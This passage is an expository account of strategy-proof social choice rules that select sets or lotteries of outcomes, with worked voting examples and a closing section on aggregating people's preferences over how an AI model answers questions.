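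If she expects each member of a shortlist to have an equal chance of being chosen, lying raises her average utility from 5 to 6⅓. *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) describes a more cautious comparison, which Jerry Kelly introduced in 1977. It counts one set as better than another only if every member of the first is better than every member of the second. By this standard nobody can manipulate the rule, since an honest report always puts the voter's favourite on the shortlist and no outcome is better for her than her favourite.

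In 2001, Salvador Barberà, Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen studied voters who compare sets by expected utility. They assumed that every single outcome is in the range, so that for each x the rule sometimes selects {x} alone. They found different rules for two domains:

- If voters may have any beliefs about which member of a set will eventually win, a strategy-proof rule always selects one fixed voter's favourite.
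- If voters expect every member to have an equal chance, the rule may also select the union of two fixed voters' favourites.

The range condition works here as it did for single outcomes. The set a voter likes best contains only her favourite outcome, so by fact 2 the rule must select {x} whenever everyone likes x best.

Suppose two voters use the union rule and voter 2 votes for c. Voter 1 can then reach {c}, or c with any one other outcome. If shortlisted outcomes have equal chances, she does best by voting for her favourite, but she might do better with another vote if she has her own beliefs about the chances. Suppose a, b and c are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her, and she thinks their chances of winning the final choice are 10%, 60% and 30%. If only a and c are on the shortlist, a's chance becomes a quarter, so {a, c} is worth 1.5. In {b, c}, b's chance is two thirds, so that shortlist is worth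 1⅔ and she does better by voting for b. The first domain contains both kinds of voter, so it allows fewer rules. With three voters, the union rule is not strategy-proof even with equal chances, as the first example shows.

Karmokar and colleagues study rules that select lotteries over sets of outcomes. If a unanimous favourite must win and voters may hold any beliefs about which outcome in the set will be chosen, the only strategy-proof rules are random dictatorships. If voters instead consider every outcome in the set equally likely, a strategy-proof rule usually picks a pair of voters at random and selects the set of their favourites. With exactly three outcomes and at least four voters, however, there are other strategy-proof rules that are not mixtures of deterministic ones.

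John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz's theorem of 2000 also allows voters to hold different beliefs about how a tie will be resolved, but it assumes much less than a full comparison of sets. Its usual form considers only optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. If neither can gain by lying, there are at least three outcomes and each can win alone, then there is a voter whose favourite is always in the selected set. That voter need not be a dictator, since the shortlist of everyone's favourites meets these conditions. An honest vote puts the voter's best outcome on the list, and no vote can remove the outcomes that others chose. Barberà, Dutta and Sen's stronger conclusion depends on their voters making more comparisons.

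### How many outcomes a rule may select

Some committees must select a certain number of outcomes, such as the recipients of k available organs or the finalists in a piano competition. In Campbell and Kelly, in *A leximin characterization of strategy-proof and non-resolute social choice procedures*, voters compare two sets by their worst members, then by their second worst if the worst are the same, and so on. If one set runs out first, the larger set is better. Campbell and Kelly assume that if the smallest set in the range has k members, every set of k outcomes is in the range. The sizes in the range then determine which strategy-proof rules are possible:

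| Sizes of the selected sets | Strategy-proof rules |
|---|---|
| Always k | One voter's k favourite outcomes |
| From 1 up to k | The union of k fixed voters' favourites |
| From at least 2 up to a larger number | None |

A committee that awards between one and four medals can therefore use the favourites of four fixed members. A piano jury that must send two or three finalists to the next round has no such rule. It could try taking the favourites of three judges and, if they all agree, adding the first judge's second choice. Suppose all three like *a* best, the first judge likes *b* second, and the second judge prefers *c* to *b*. If the second judge votes honestly, the finalists are {*a*, *b*}, but voting for *c* changes them to {*a*, *c*}, which that judge prefers.

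The usual option-set proof does not cover these cases, because it needs preferences that voters comparing sets cannot have. If a voter ranks w, x, y and z in that order, no reasonable comparison puts {y, z} above {w, x}. Campbell and Kelly note that even the small linked domains require more varied preferences than these voters can have.

### Choosing how an AI model behaves

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) applies option sets to disagreements about how an AI model should answer questions. The paper assumes that each possible answer has a fixed list of numerical features, and that a person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of those features. People differ only in their weights. A single list of numbers, the model's *impact*, then determines each person's average gain from the model's answers.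 Because a model can randomize among answers, the set of possible impacts is convex. Choosing a model amounts to choosing a point in this set.

The option-set equivalence also holds when the menus contain impacts instead of outcomes. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this form "exact but implicit". It gives no method for constructing menus from which everybody's best choice is the same impact. They note that no explicit description exists even for lotteries over finitely many outcomes.

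They therefore study a family of rules they can describe, in which people vote separately on each question. Suppose each question has two answers and five people vote. If three prefer the first answer, the model could give it 60% of the time. Each person then adds 20 percentage points to the chance of the answer she prefers, and exaggerating how strongly she feels has no effect. On average, this has the same effect as a random dictatorship. The model could instead always give the majority's answer, which is also strategy-proof but is not a random dictatorship. Hylland's theorem does not exclude this rule because weighted sums of fixed features allow fewer preferences than his theorem requires.

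One model with suitable probabilities can match the average impact of random dictatorship, exactly or as closely as we like, so the rule does not require a separate model for each person. But random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the highest possible total utility when a few people care strongly about something that most others mildly oppose. The loss was limited in four sets of real preferences, including choices about kidney allocation and chatbot answers. If the chosen features leave out something people care about, the rule is strategy-proof only for the approximate preferences that the features can express.
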